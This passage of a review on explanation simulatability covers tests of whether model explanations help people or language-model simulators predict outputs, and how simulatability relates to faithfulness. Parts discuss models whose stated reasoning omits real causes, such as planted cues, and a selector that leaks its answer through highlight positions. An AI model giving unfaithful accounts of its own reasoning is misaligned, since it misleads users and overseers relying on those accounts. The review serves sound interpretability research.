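Several things could explain why these results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues. People may learn less from explanations than language models do. The questions also differ, because a description of a patient lists everything the model knows about the case, whereas a StrategyQA question can depend on any fact about the world. GPT-4 is also older than most of the 18 models.

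### Words, sentences and chains of thought

Hong and Roth's next paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, appeared in June 2026 and compared self-explanations with feature attributions. The paper tested explanations of three small models, which answered questions about a Wikipedia passage or said that the passage didn't contain the answer. The simulator, GPT-5 mini, had to predict the model's exact answer to a second question about the same passage.

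The researchers turned the parts of the passage with the highest attribution scores into a sentence, using either a fixed template ("The model mainly relies on the following sentences") or a language model for more fluent phrasing. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
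| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc self-explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rephrased by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Single words barely helped the simulator, even though the attribution method had identified them as important. A whole sentence helped far more, and showing the top three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. The fluent versions did much worse than the stiff templates, so fluent writing did not make up for a lack of quoted evidence.

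Chains of thought came first by a wide margin, but two other studies found no such advantage. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, they were no better than post-hoc explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' chains of thought were less useful than the explanations they gave to users. The chains averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the simulators may have had trouble finding what mattered in the chains. The explanations also came with a list of the most important factors, whereas the post-hoc explanations in the June study were short justifications.

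A model's reasoning about one question on a passage can also help a simulator answer the next one, because it contains information about the passage as well as about the model. In one case, the simulator had to predict what a model would say when asked for the founding date of an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and without an explanation it predicted 1890. The model's chain of thought included the observation that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Given this, the simulator correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

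A swap test supports this reading. Llama's chains of thought improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models by an average of 18.2, so about three quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. That share is smaller than in the experiment with patients and employees, but in both tests most of an explanation's usefulness came from information that another model could have supplied.

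### Models that nobody has tested this way

The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so the results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Because the commercial models showed no trend, it is hard to guess how these newer ones would score. Newer simulators would probably also change the scores. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained less from explanations than the weaker simulators did, and a more capable simulator might predict many answers without any explanation.

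The kinds of question are also limited. Mayne and colleagues asked about cases in which a model had no obvious reason to misrepresent its reasoning, and they leave open whether explanations would be as useful if it did. NSG, like most earlier tests, also needs a fixed set of possible answers. Karvonen and colleagues turned prompts from real conversations into yes-or-no predictions, but found no gains from three tools that read a model's internal activity.

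## Language models in place of human readers

Language models made most of the predictions behind the newest simulatability scores, including those in Mayne and colleagues' comparison of 18 models. Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed simulation as a way to learn what people get from an explanation. A score based on a language model's predictions measures this only if that language model is an adequate substitute for a human reader.

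### Seven dollars or 400 hours

The main argument for replacing human readers with language models is that models cost less. *ALMANACS* had ten people work 40 hours each on 1,848 prompts to check its results against human predictions. *ConSim* ran GPT-4o-mini on 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. Hase and colleagues wrote that they would have preferred to use only expert human simulators, but covering less than 1% of their data took 1,800 responses.

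With a language model making the predictions, a developer can also revise and retest an explanation method hundreds of times, which would not be feasible with a panel of volunteers. *ALMANACS* mentions a project that produced an explanation for every neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL, far more than people could evaluate.

Tests with models are also easier to repeat. A model can predict the same item first without the explanation and then with it. It retains nothing from the first attempt, so it can't improve through practice, as the students Hase and Bansal tested might have.

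A language model can stand in for human readers only if explanations help it in the way they would help a person. How closely the two must match depends on the purpose. A bank choosing between two explanation methods needs the one that helps the language model more to also help its loan officers more. To predict that a method will add 15 points to the officers' accuracy, the bank also needs the size of the gain to match.

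Some papers support this premise with results from other tasks. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a language model as the simulator and measures faithfulness by the simulator's accuracy in new situations. It calls language models a practical proxy for costly human studies and cites evidence that their preferences between texts often match people's. But someone who is good at picking the better of two essays may still be bad at using an explanation to predict how a loan model will treat the next applicant.

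### How often people and models agree

Hase and colleagues tested the premise more directly. Three of them acted as the simulator on 600 cases, some with explanations by people and some with those by their best system. They then compared their predictions with those of T5, the small language model that normally filled that role.

They first compared judgements of whether each explanation leaked the output, meaning that the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone. T5 and the experts agreed on 468 of the 600 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.53 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship). In 87 of the other 132 cases, the experts could predict the output and T5 couldn't.

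Agreement was much weaker on whether an explanation helped. For single items, the correlation between the experts' gains and T5's was 0.29.

| Effect of the explanation on T5 | Cases | Same effect on the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Turned a wrong prediction into a right one | 159 | 50 |
| Made no difference | 356 | 278 |
| Turned a right prediction into a wrong one | 85 | 23 |

When an explanation helped T5, it helped the experts less than a third of the time. The experts could often already predict the output from the input alone. Explanations that misled T5 usually left the experts' accuracy unchanged.

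The comparison is somewhat unfair to T5. No expert saw the same case in two conditions, so each human effect was measured by comparing different people's answers, which adds noise. T5 had also trained on the explained model's outputs, while the experts had no training period. That may be partly why T5 was better at predicting models and the experts were better at predicting people, with an average difference of about 13 points.

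Chen and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a stronger simulator. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 75% of the time, kappa is 0.25 ÷ 0.50 = 0.5.

| Who is compared | StrategyQA | Human preference data |
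|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as much as people agreed with each other, but this was easy to achieve on the preference data, where people barely agreed. The comparison shows that GPT-4 draws roughly the same conclusions from an explanation as a person would. Because everyone had read the explanation, it doesn't show that the explanation improves GPT-4's predictions as much as a person's.

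In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth compared predictions made with and without explanations. They report that the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched people's 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them; random guessing would match half the time. Those figures correspond to GPT-3.5, the weaker of their two simulators. For GPT-4.1, the average over the seven types of question is about 57% both with and without explanations.

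On average, people's and models' predictions did not move closer together after both read an explanation, as they should have if both took the same information from it. But agreement shifted a lot on some types of follow-up question. GPT-4.1's agreement with people rose from 34% to 60% when the question involved an imagined change in conditions, and fell from 66% to 48% when it included added facts. Some of this is probably noise, since there were only 50 starting questions, and agreement may have been lower because the models could decline to make a prediction.

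### The same accuracy by different routes

Matching human accuracy would not show that a language model can replace human readers either. Suppose a loan officer and a language model each predict 80% of a loan model's decisions correctly. They agree about every applicant if they make the same mistakes, but about only 60% of applicants if their mistakes never overlap, and 68% if their mistakes are independent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

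Even if a language model and a human reader make identical predictions after reading the explanations, the explanations may not have helped them equally. In the invented loan example, the explanations raised the human reader's accuracy from 70% to 85%, but a language model trained on a lot of text about lending might score 85% with or without them.

Conversely, a model can benefit from something people can't use. *ALMANACS* gives an extreme case, an "explanation" that copies the explained model's weights. A computer could then simulate the model perfectly, but nobody would understand it any better. The simulator should therefore benefit only from explanations people can read, but no experiment has shown that language models meet this condition. A long list of weighted words is a less extreme case. A language model can consult the whole list for each prediction, whereas people forget much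 of what they have read, as did the participants who lost sight of their decision tree. Pruthi and colleagues' highlighted words, which helped a student model but not people, may be another case.

### A benchmark on which explanations didn't help

The *ALMANACS* benchmark uses a language model as the simulator and was designed with several of these problems in mind. If its questions were about calculus, an explanation that only taught calculus would help the simulator predict any model that was good at calculus, without containing any information about that model. The benchmark therefore uses questions with no objectively correct answer, on 12 topics such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and flattery of users.

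Each topic has 15 templates, which are short scenarios with five blanks and 15 possible phrases per blank. The researchers picked templates on which a simple statistical model predicted the answers badly. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so a simulator can't succeed just by recalling similar cases.

The explained models were two small language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions with the explained model's answers, and an explanation of each answer except in the control condition. It then estimated the probability that the model would answer yes. The test question itself came without an explanation. The score for a question is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real probability *y* and the estimate *ŷ*:

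divergence = *y* log(*y* ÷ *ŷ*) + (1 − *y*) log((1 − *y*) ÷ (1 − *ŷ*))

A perfect estimate scores 0. If the real probability is 80% and GPT-4 estimates 60%, the divergence is about 0.09 with natural logarithms, which is close to the typical result.

| What GPT-4 saw with the examples | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
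| The model's own rationale | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Most important words, by attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Most important words, by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The explanations affected GPT-4's predictions on some individual topics. The 7-billion-parameter model's rationales about situational awareness misled GPT-4 badly, raising the divergence from 0.12 to 0.27.

This null result could mean that GPT-4 can't use explanations at all. To check, the researchers replaced the explained model with a simple formula they had written. Without an explanation, GPT-4's divergence was 0.54. A vague description of which phrases pushed the answer towards yes reduced it to 0.30, and the formula's actual weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, at least of a simple model, and the four standard methods apparently didn't supply one.

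The ten human labellers saw the same examples as GPT-4 for questions on five of the topics. Across all five combined, no explanation clearly helped either the people or GPT-4. This agreement is limited evidence that GPT-4 can replace human readers, because both tests may have been too insensitive to detect a benefit. On hiring decisions, rationales and highlighted words did help people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 predicted almost everything better than people did, so it may have had less to learn. The researchers conclude that their benchmark is more likely to miss a useful explanation than to credit a useless one.

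### Ranking methods with disguised classes

*ConSim* tests which methods produce the most useful concept explanations. The explained models classify texts, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. The simulator is first given a description of the task, sometimes with a list of the concepts that matter for each class. In most conditions, it is then given 20 texts with the explained model's outputs. Finally, it predicts the outputs for 20 new texts. The explained model is wrong on half of the texts.

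Explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's predictions when the real class names were visible. The researchers suspected that it was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts. When they disguised the names, GPT-4o-mini had to infer what each class was from the examples and explanations, and the explanations clearly improved its predictions.

*ConSim* combines settings of unequal difficulty by treating each one as a vote between methods. Non-negative matrix factorization, which describes a model's internal state as a sum of patterns that can only add to each other, ranked first. Sparse autoencoders, networks that describe the state with a few active patterns out of many, tied for second with independent component analysis. Two methods that compress the state into as few dimensions as possible ranked below giving no explanation.

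Two versions of Gemini 1.5 produced nearly the same ranking as GPT-4o-mini on a subset of the tests. The ranking is therefore less likely to depend on the quirks of one simulator, but the three language models may share tendencies that people lack. The paper acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods the same way.

### Solving the task instead of simulating the model

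In September 2026, Poché and colleagues published a replication of *ConSim*, which Poché had also led. They explained new models, used six datasets and four fairly small simulators, and tested feature attributions and written rationales as well as concept explanations. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before.

However, the gains were small. With class names visible, three of the simulators averaged between 64% and 68% in every condition. Concept explanations generally added one to three points, attributions gave a significant gain with only one simulator, and rationales gave none. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with every kind of explanation.

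Poché and colleagues propose a shortcut hypothesis, according to which the simulators' predictions depend mainly on what they already know about the task, and explanations change them only slightly. The scores above 70% that simulators got from the class names alone support this. They are higher than they look, because the explained model was wrong on half of the test items:

score = ½ × share matched where the model is right + ½ × share matched where it is wrong

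If a model answers 50 of 100 test items correctly, a simulator that matches 70 of its outputs must reproduce at least 20 of its 50 errors, or 40%, because at most 50 of the matches can be correct outputs. If the simulator matches only 45 of the correct outputs, it must reproduce 25 of the errors, or half.

A simulator that solved the task perfectly would reproduce none of the explained model's errors and score 50%. The shortcut must therefore depend partly on the simulators making the same mistakes as the explained model, presumably because some texts are ambiguous or have doubtful labels. For example, both could answer "physician" for a surgeon's biography that mostly describes seeing patients. Balancing right and wrong outputs, as Hase and Bansal did, doesn't remove these shared mistakes.

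On IMDB film reviews, the language models used as simulators mostly classified the reviews correctly rather than predicting the explained model's answers. Given just the class names, they matched the correct labels more than 90% of the time. In every condition, they agreed with the explained model between 45% and 53% of the time, about as often as a perfect classifier of reviews would.

Other results support the same conclusion. Between any two conditions, 77% to 90% of predictions were identical, even when one condition had only class names and the other had examples and explanations. The quality of the concepts hardly mattered. The method that described "dentist" with dental terms and the one that used academic terms both averaged 71.2% on a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and the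 simulator's own knowledge was therefore less useful.

The instructions don't seem to be the problem. The standard prompt asked the simulators only to assign a class and didn't mention another model, but scores generally fell when Poché and colleagues told them to reproduce a classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree".

Small gains could also mean that the explanations contained little useful information. The students in Hase and Bansal's study and the participants in Arora and colleagues' study gained little from several similar methods, and nobody suggests that they were all taking a shortcut. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the simulators ignore explanations, but they find a shared flaw in the test more plausible than separate failures of concepts, attributions and rationales. A control like the formula with known weights in *ALMANACS* would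 help to tell the two possibilities apart.

### Explanations that only name the class

Disguising the class names blocks the shortcut, but an explanation can make it available again by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues showed this with classes-as-concepts, a mock explanation method that only names each class.

For the bank, the mock explanation would be that Class_0 corresponds to "approve". A simulator given this explanation can judge on its own who deserves a loan, then translate its verdicts into the disguised labels.

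The mock method scored only 0.2 points higher than no explanation when class names were visible, which isn't a significant difference, but 13.8 points higher when they were disguised. With the names disguised, the best real method, a sparse autoencoder, scored about 11.6 points higher than no explanation, 2.2 points below the mock method. Some of its gain may reflect real information about the explained model. But a concept such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" also reveals which class is "dentist", and the test can't separate the two effects. People who use a classifier normally know its class names, so revealing them wouldn't help them.

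### Five recommendations and a missing comparison

Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers who use model simulators

- include more of the explained model's errors in the test
- add a baseline that leaks the labels, such as classes-as-concepts
- use several simulators, report each one's results separately and prefer the more capable ones
- repeat the test often enough for stable estimates, and report the size of effects as well as their significance
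- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge

Including more of the model's errors helps only up to a point. If the model is wrong on 80% of the items, a simulator that solves the task perfectly scores only 20%. But with two classes, a simulator that notices the pattern can score 80% by always giving the wrong answer, again without understanding the model. If the model is wrong on half the items, both strategies score 50%, no better than guessing.

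Capable simulators may make better use of a good explanation, but they tend to gain less from explanations and can solve more tasks without help. The replication doesn't show which effect is stronger because it didn't test any large simulators, and those it did test had probably seen these tasks in training. A leakage baseline shows that a ranking is suspect but doesn't correct it.

None of the five recommendations tests whether people would benefit from the same explanations as models. To test this, researchers would have to give people and models the same items, with and without several kinds of explanation, and compare the gains. *ALMANACS* came closest, but none of its explanations clearly helped people or models overall, so it couldn't show whether useful explanations would rank in the same order for both.

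## How simulatability relates to faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a regulator asks the bank why its loan model rejects so many applicants from one part of town. The bank can show that its explanations help readers predict the model's decisions, raising their accuracy from 70% to 85%, but the regulator wants to know whether the explanations give the model's real reasons. Researchers often treat these as the same question. Mayne and colleagues, for example, present their normalized gain as a measure of faithfulness, but whether it measures faithfulness depends partly on how the term is defined.

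Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it.

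They also argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who knew the model's reasoning well enough to check wouldn't need the explanation. People's opinions of an explanation therefore measure its plausibility. A simulation test largely avoids this objection because people predict the model's output instead of judging the explanation, and their predictions are checked against what the model actually outputs.

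### Assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed existing tests of faithfulness and found three recurring assumptions but no shared definition. Simulation depends on what they call the model assumption, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. Researchers can test a small decision tree by running it and counting how often it agrees with the model. They can't run a text explanation, so people have to work out which decisions it implies, which is how Jacovi and Goldberg understand forward simulation.

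The model assumption is false in one direction, because two models can give the same answers through different processes. One program could answer multiplication questions up to 12 × 12 by repeated addition, and another could look the answers up in a table. A reader who thinks both programs add will predict every answer correctly but be wrong about how the second one works. The other direction is safer, because if two deterministic programs give different answers to the same question, their processes must differ somewhere. Wrong predictions are therefore stronger evidence against an explanation than correct predictions are for it.

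The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If the loan model rejects two nearly identical applicants, a faithful method should explain both rejections in nearly the same way. Pinto and Paquette call this stability and consider it a prerequisite for faithfulness.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Under this assumption, researchers can test a feature attribution by deleting the highest-scoring features and checking whether the decision changes. The assumption fails if, for instance, late payments count against an applicant only when debt is also high.

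Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail a strict test of faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and so will diverge from it on some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task or kind of input. Simulation gain is attractive partly because it also comes in degrees.

### A true account that people misread

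Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, later argued that faithfulness isn't enough. Drawing on social science, they distinguished two parts of explaining behaviour: causal attribution, which identifies the events that led to a decision, and social attribution, which identifies the intentions behind it. Faithfulness covers only the causal part, but people also attribute intentions to a model's behaviour.

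Their main example is a system with two components. A selector highlights part of a text, and a predictor classifies the text from the highlighted words alone. Researchers had considered such highlights faithful because the predictor provably receives nothing else. But suppose the system is given this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews. It has also learned to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid citing that word. It therefore highlights "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative".

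The highlight accurately shows the predictor's input. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the output positive, but a reader will conclude from the highlight that the system based its rating of the film on the word "disappointed".

A selector could even pass on its answer through the positions of the highlights, as in the trivial code that Pruthi and colleagues tested. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this was possible by training a separate classifier to predict the outputs of three real systems from the positions of the highlights alone. On two sets of film reviews, the classifier scored between 52% and 69%, where guessing would score 50%. The positions therefore carry some information about the output, though this doesn't prove that the predictors used it.

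Jacovi and Goldberg call a faithful explanation "aligned" if the model's process matches what people think it is. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that alignment applies only to interpretations, because evidence such as a set of scores means nothing until someone interprets it. It also warns that reading intentions into a model can make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

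According to Hase and colleagues, simulatability mainly captures causal attribution and not necessarily social attribution. The two are hard to separate when the simulator is a person. Someone who thinks the word "disappointed" made the model label the review negative will predict the same label for the version about Hawaii. They will be wrong because they misinterpreted an accurate highlight. A simulation test can therefore expose a misleading explanation, provided the researcher thinks to change the right word.

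### Special case, measure or supplement

Chen and colleagues describe simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. They say researchers usually measure faithfulness by testing whether another model can learn to predict the explained model's outputs from its explanations. Simulatability also requires the predictor to be human. By this account, a printout of the model's weights is perfectly faithful but not simulatable, because only a computer can use it to predict the outputs.

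This follows only if faithfulness means that someone or something can recover the outputs from the explanation. If it means an accurate account of the model's reasoning, simulatability isn't a special case of it. For example, a reader who believes that the table-lookup program adds can predict its outputs, but that explanation is unfaithful because the program looks up its answers.

Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. They liken self-explanations to LIME explanations, which are also useful because they show how the model behaves on nearby inputs. They therefore describe an NSG of 1, where every prediction is right, as perfect faithfulness.

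Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, want researchers to measure faithfulness as well as simulatability, because people may predict a model's behavior from their knowledge of the world and ignore the explanation. This was a fair criticism of Chen and colleagues' precision score, which had no baseline. Simulation gain answers much of the objection by subtracting the predictions that readers would have got right without the explanation. But it can't correct for an explanation that only reminds readers of something they know.

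### Testing the argument step by step

The claim that simulation gain measures faithfulness needs more premises than the principle behind it:

1. A faithful explanation gives the criteria by which the model reached its answer.
2. The model applies the same criteria to related inputs.
3. The reader can understand and apply these criteria, and didn't know them already.
4. Therefore, a faithful explanation improves the reader's predictions on related inputs.
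5. Nothing else in an explanation improves those predictions.
6. Therefore, the improvement measures how faithful the explanation is.

Mayne and colleagues defend step 4, the inference from faithfulness to better predictions. They accept that better predictions alone don't confirm that an explanation contains the model's real criteria. Reading a high score as evidence of faithfulness also requires something like premise 5.

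A case from Madsen and colleagues counts against premise 1. They asked models to black out the words that mattered for classifying a text, and called the result faithful if the model could no longer classify what remained. A model could pass this test by blacking out everything, which would reveal none of its criteria. Madsen and colleagues didn't see any model do this, but they agree that it would be of little use to people. A defender of the premise can require explanations to be specific as well as true. The measure then rewards both detail and faithfulness, which may be what most users want.

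Premise 2 fails when a true reason covers only one input. Suppose the loan network rejected an applicant because her record exactly matches that of someone in its training data who defaulted. An explanation that reports this is faithful, but it won't help anyone predict decisions about other applicants. The defender can reply that the test uses the wrong inputs. The explanation implies that changing one unimportant detail of her application may reverse the rejection, and the bank can check this. But the explanation would still score zero on a test of ordinary applicants, so the gain depends on how widely a reason applies as well as on whether it is true.

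The printed weights are a problem for premise 3 because the reader can't understand them. The experienced loan officer is also a problem, because someone who already knows that the model rejects people with two late payments gains nothing from a true explanation of that rule. Pinto and Paquette accept that simulation tests measure faithfulness and intelligibility together, since a participant needs an explanation that is both accurate and understandable. The two are independent, so you can't tell from a low score which one is missing.

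A defender could let a computer read the weights, but would then have to credit explanations that no person can use. It seems better to say that the gain measures faithfulness only among explanations that the simulator can read and doesn't already know. Self-explanations in ordinary sentences mostly meet the first condition.

The most serious problems concern premise 5. Suppose the loan model decides by postcode alone, but its explanation cites low income. Income and postcode lead to the same decision for 90 of 100 test applicants, because richer and poorer people mostly live in different areas. A reader who believes the false explanation will predict 90 decisions correctly. If the reader would have predicted 70 correctly without it, the false explanation has a gain of 20 points, compared with 30 for the true one.

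Here the defender should choose inputs that distinguish the two explanations. If income and postcode imply different decisions for half of the applicants, the false explanation, which cites income, yields 50% accuracy, and the true one, which cites postcode, yields 100%. Pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode are even better, since the false explanation implies that both will get the same decision. Pairs who differ in both features are less useful.

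This reply works only for reasons somebody has thought of. If no one at the bank suspects that the model uses postcode, no one will vary it separately from income. And if income and postcode always went together among real applicants, the false explanation would still predict the model's decisions about them perfectly. The regulator would mind this, though a manager who wants to forecast approvals might not.

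An explanation can also help readers predict the model without giving reasons if it just lists outputs. Suppose readers are told that the model would approve Ahmed and Brown and reject Clark. They will score 100% if they are tested on those three people. Testing them on people who aren't in the list avoids this problem, but a very small model can have a list that includes everyone. With five yes-or-no inputs, there are only 32 possible applicants, so a complete list leaves nobody to test on. That list is accurate and lets anyone predict the model perfectly, but it doesn't explain why the model decides as it does. A language model's explanation could similarly include a prediction of its own output, such as "I would say the same if he were ten years older."

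Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with the system's reasoning, but users who trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights will make better decisions. The highlights would also help in forward simulation. If there are two possible outputs and the reader knows the correct one, highlighted words mean that the model gave it and highlighted punctuation means that it gave the other. They don't help the reader predict outputs on other inputs, so this case is a stronger objection to forward simulation than to the test by Mayne and colleagues.

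In that test, most of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model. But two models that gave the same answer may well have used similar criteria, in which case one model's explanation could be largely true of the other. The swap therefore doesn't show that the benefit comes from something other than true criteria, so it isn't direct evidence against premise 5.

Together, the cases support a weaker claim than step 6. If a reader understood the explanation and the new input required no extra facts, failing to predict the model counts against the explanation. A correct prediction counts in its favour only to the extent that the test inputs rule out other reasons for the same outputs.

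### Ratings and predictions

Hase and Bansal's students gave the first sign that people don't prefer the explanations that best help them predict a model. If they did, researchers could replace simulation tests with ratings. Hase and colleagues then asked online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, explanations written by people and by four systems for 200 items from each of two datasets, CoS-E and e-SNLI. The table groups the average ratings by how each explanation affected the simulator's prediction and by whether it leaked the output.

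| Explanations | Spoiled a right prediction | Made no difference | Corrected a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E, leaking | 2.39 | 2.65 | 2.58 |
| CoS-E, non-leaking | 2.31 | 2.40 | 2.28 |
| e-SNLI, leaking | 2.96 | 3.25 | 3.18 |
| e-SNLI, non-leaking | 2.78 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

Explanations that corrected a prediction never got the highest average rating. Leaking explanations were rated higher than non-leaking ones in every column, and in a regression, leakage was the strongest predictor of ratings on both datasets. Some averages have margins of error of up to 0.46 either way, so small differences between columns mean little, but the effect of leakage is clearer. People may like explanations that point to a definite answer.

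Chen and colleagues compared plausibility with precision, the share of a model's follow-up answers that readers predicted correctly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each explained every question using two methods, and people rated how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. Among explanations for the same question, plausibility and precision were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.012 by one standard measure and 0.021 by another.

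If the ratings and precision scores were strongly related, their correlation would probably be higher than 0.02, even with random errors in the ratings weakening it. Neither measure was just noise, since two people's ratings of the same explanation correlated at about 0.38 and the precision scores consistently favoured GPT-4. Still, all four explanations came from fluent language models, and a wider range that included obvious nonsense might have shown some relationship.

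### How people read a model's reasoning

People can misread a model's reasoning text even when the model uses it. Such text seems to offer more than a plausible story, because the model produces it before the answer and uses it as input. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, on simple arithmetic problems. They deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the model had depended on the deleted one.

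Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question marked four earlier sentences, and participants had to pick the one that had this effect on a given later sentence. They also saw how the later sentence would change. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time. They did better with DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than with Qwen 3 (21%).

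In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice of earlier sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model began to plan its next step instead of stating the distance. Many readers would pick the earlier sentence that repeats the numbers in the problem.

This is a counterfactual simulation task in which the changed input is the reasoning text itself, and people failed it. But they failed to predict how the text would continue, which is a narrower failure than not knowing what the answer depends on. In the example, the problem still contained the 60 metres, so deleting a sentence that repeated the number removed no information. A different next sentence also need not lead to a different answer.

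Readers also overlook what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people online and showed each person one picture of a social situation, with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable and the reasoning behind it. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and introduced an error into the rest.

| Reasoning text | Participants who reported an error | Trust in the system (1 to 7) |
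|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| With a step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust in the system correlated strongly with agreement with its verdict (0.82). Confident wording made people less likely to report an error but hardly affected their trust. The low figure for missing steps matters most for faithfulness, because an explanation that leaves out one of the model's reasons is also incomplete. An omitted reason may be harder to catch than the errors in this study, which left a gap in the argument that a careful reader could find. For example, "She was rejected because of two late payments" has no such gap, even if the model also used her postcode.

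Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether reasoning text helps people catch wrong answers. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong. The last column below is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

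| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Post-hoc argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning text and post-hoc explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2. Their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest for the group that saw no explanation. The figures better support the finding that only the arguments on both sides noticeably helped people reject wrong answers, but the groups were so small that even this needs to be replicated. Participants judged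 whether answers were correct and didn't predict the model, so the study concerns trust more than simulatability.

People prefer summaries and post-hoc explanations to the reasoning text that a model actually uses. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants gave DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning a median rating of 3.33 for having no major gaps, compared with 4.54 for summaries of it and 4.26 for post-hoc explanations. They also found the raw text more demanding to read. The paper lists this rating under "faithfulness", but a reader's impression of gaps reflects plausibility. A summary can read better than the original because it leaves out things that influenced the answer.

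### Cues, inserted words and changed concepts

Other researchers test faithfulness without asking anyone to predict the model. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues in prompts, Atanasova and colleagues inserted words into inputs, and Lanham and colleagues altered chains of thought. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton and colleagues changed whole concepts. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes the weaknesses of the first three tests, and Mayne and colleagues object to the fourth.

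| What the researchers change | Sign of an unfaithful explanation | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| They add a cue, such as a suggested answer | The cue changes the answer, but the chain of thought doesn't mention it | The model may not recognise the cue's influence |
| They insert words that change the answer | The explanation doesn't mention the words | The new words may have drawn the model's attention to another part of the text |
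| They cut the chain of thought short or add a mistake | The answer stays the same | The model may not have needed the chain of thought |
| They change a concept in the question | The concepts that affect the answer most aren't the ones the explanation mentions | Changing one concept at a time misses effects of combinations |

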